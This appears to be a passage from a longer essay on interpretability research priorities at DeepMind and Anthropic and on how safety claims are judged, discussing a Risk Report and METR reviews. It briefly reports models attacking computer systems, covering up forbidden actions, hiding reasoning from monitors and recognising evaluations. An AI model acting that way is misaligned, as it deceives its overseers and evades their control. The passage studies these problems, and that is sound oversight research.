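DeepMind's team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in March 2025. In the December essay, it gave up near-complete reverse engineering of networks as its main goal, in favour of what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. The ambitious goals seemed far out of reach, though the team still saw real partial progress and did not claim that work towards them was useless or should stop.

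Its account of its own mistakes is unusually specific. For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. It could improve this score, but did not know what the remaining error meant or how small that error needed to be. It had started this work because SAEs might provide an interpretable description of any activation, but six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether they could.

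The team's remedy is the *proxy task*, an objectively scored task, such as detecting harmful requests, that stands in for the real goal. When choosing one, researchers should ask whether success would make them believe they were closer to that goal. The team wants tests that a failing method is unlikely to pass. It also recommends trying simple methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this with the work on Claude's evaluation awareness, where plain steering did better than more complex methods.

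Nanda had helped found the field, so he was also revising his own earlier view. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with him, summarized Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of interpretability he had once dreamed of is "probably dead". Nanda no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

The new standard of beating baselines could be an overcorrection. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that interpretability methods have to compete with baselines that don't share their extra burdens. The methods that beat the baseline survive, but they may not be the ones that produced understanding. The post adds that the goal of performance crowds out the goal of understanding because only performance is measured. Its example is tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led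 to a description, and the description may include thoughts that the model never had.

The neuron case gives this worry some support. Even in 2026, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, so a team that looked only at that score would have dropped them and missed their use in finding hidden behaviours. But the field can't simply rely on its own measures of understanding either. For more than a year, people working on SAEs optimised a score that was supposed to track understanding, and it turned out to be a poor guide. A more direct measure is to test whether an explanation predicts what a model will do after a change that nobody used in building the explanation. This is still a proxy task, but a black-box classifier cannot win at it.

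Negative results need the same care as positive ones, because a test can have a high rate of false alarms as well as false passes. Janus had to withdraw the claim that RLHF caused mode collapse, and critics' first conclusions about integrated gradients depended on how they had handled signs and black pixels.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities, but gave different reasons. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

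The reasons are mostly about demand for interpretability. The company needs it now to understand misaligned behaviour and to catch it during training and use. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

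Lindsey describes work that has become more urgent. A laboratory could make the same move whether or not its long-term research was going well, so the update is neither an admission that the older programme failed nor evidence that it was going well. Two laboratories made similar decisions within a year, but only DeepMind's reasons include a judgement on ambitious interpretability.

Anthropic wants tools that read activations because behavioural tests are getting weaker, but these tools have often failed outside the data they were developed on. A detector of unspoken misalignment will need a null model, a strong baseline and a check on unfamiliar inputs. The pressure to use it at once leaves less time for all three, and half of the dated revisions in the table took well over a year.

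### When the claim is that a model is safe

Judging whether a model is safe requires a higher standard than judging whether a tool is useful, because a mistake about safety could do irreversible harm, while a mistake about a tool usually wastes time. DeepMind lost part of a year to SAEs and still got some use out of them. Confidence of 80% is plenty for continuing to work on a method, but would be reckless for releasing a system that might cause a catastrophe.

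Claims about a model usually rest on weaker evidence than claims about a tool, too, because they cover everything the model might do in situations that haven't come up yet, while a claim about a tool can be as simple as "this probe beats that one on these prompts". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. In her view, most of the companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

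Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the more detailed attempts at such a judgment. It divides the argument about misalignment into numbered claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning that the company's models are badly misaligned across the board without its knowledge, is very unlikely. The report supports this claim with four pieces of evidence. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment, and "somewhat unlikely" based on each of evidence from models deliberately trained to be bad and a review of the actual training process.

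The conclusion is stronger than any of the four pieces of evidence would justify alone. Combining them can justify it, just as combining two imperfect tests gave 80% in the example, but only if the four are at least partly independent. A model that recognised tests could have distorted both its own assessment and the experience with its predecessors. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The company rates it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

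According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, the company also revised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". It disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised its rating of one kind of chemical and biological risk for that period. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but the gap lasted about as long as several of the errors in the table, and it affected a safeguard that was in use.

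METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument about misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They judged the report nowhere near good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also concluded that its monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

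METR judges the risk and the test separately. In terms of the example, it accepts that these models are probably safe but says that a dangerous model might well have passed the test too. Its reason for thinking they are safe is their limited capability, which will stop being reassuring as soon as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. METR says the minor changes it made after Anthropic's comments did not affect its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's written argument can find gaps in the reasoning, but they can't check the underlying data for errors.

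For its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a threshold is meant to let people act before the danger arrives. If METR is right, the models may have crossed it about a month before Anthropic published its report, and more than three months before outsiders learned of the possibility.

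Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety claims. She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and companies would find it harder to hire friendly evaluators. METR fell short of this standard in its own investigation because it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

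Her proposal would bring safety assessments closer to the conditions under which researchers found the errors in the table. Hase and colleagues could test causal tracing because Meng and colleagues had described the method exactly and anyone could download GPT-J. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, including security and competition. But if a company misreads an experiment on an unreleased model and publishes only its conclusion, outside researchers can't check that experiment the way others checked saliency maps with a random network.
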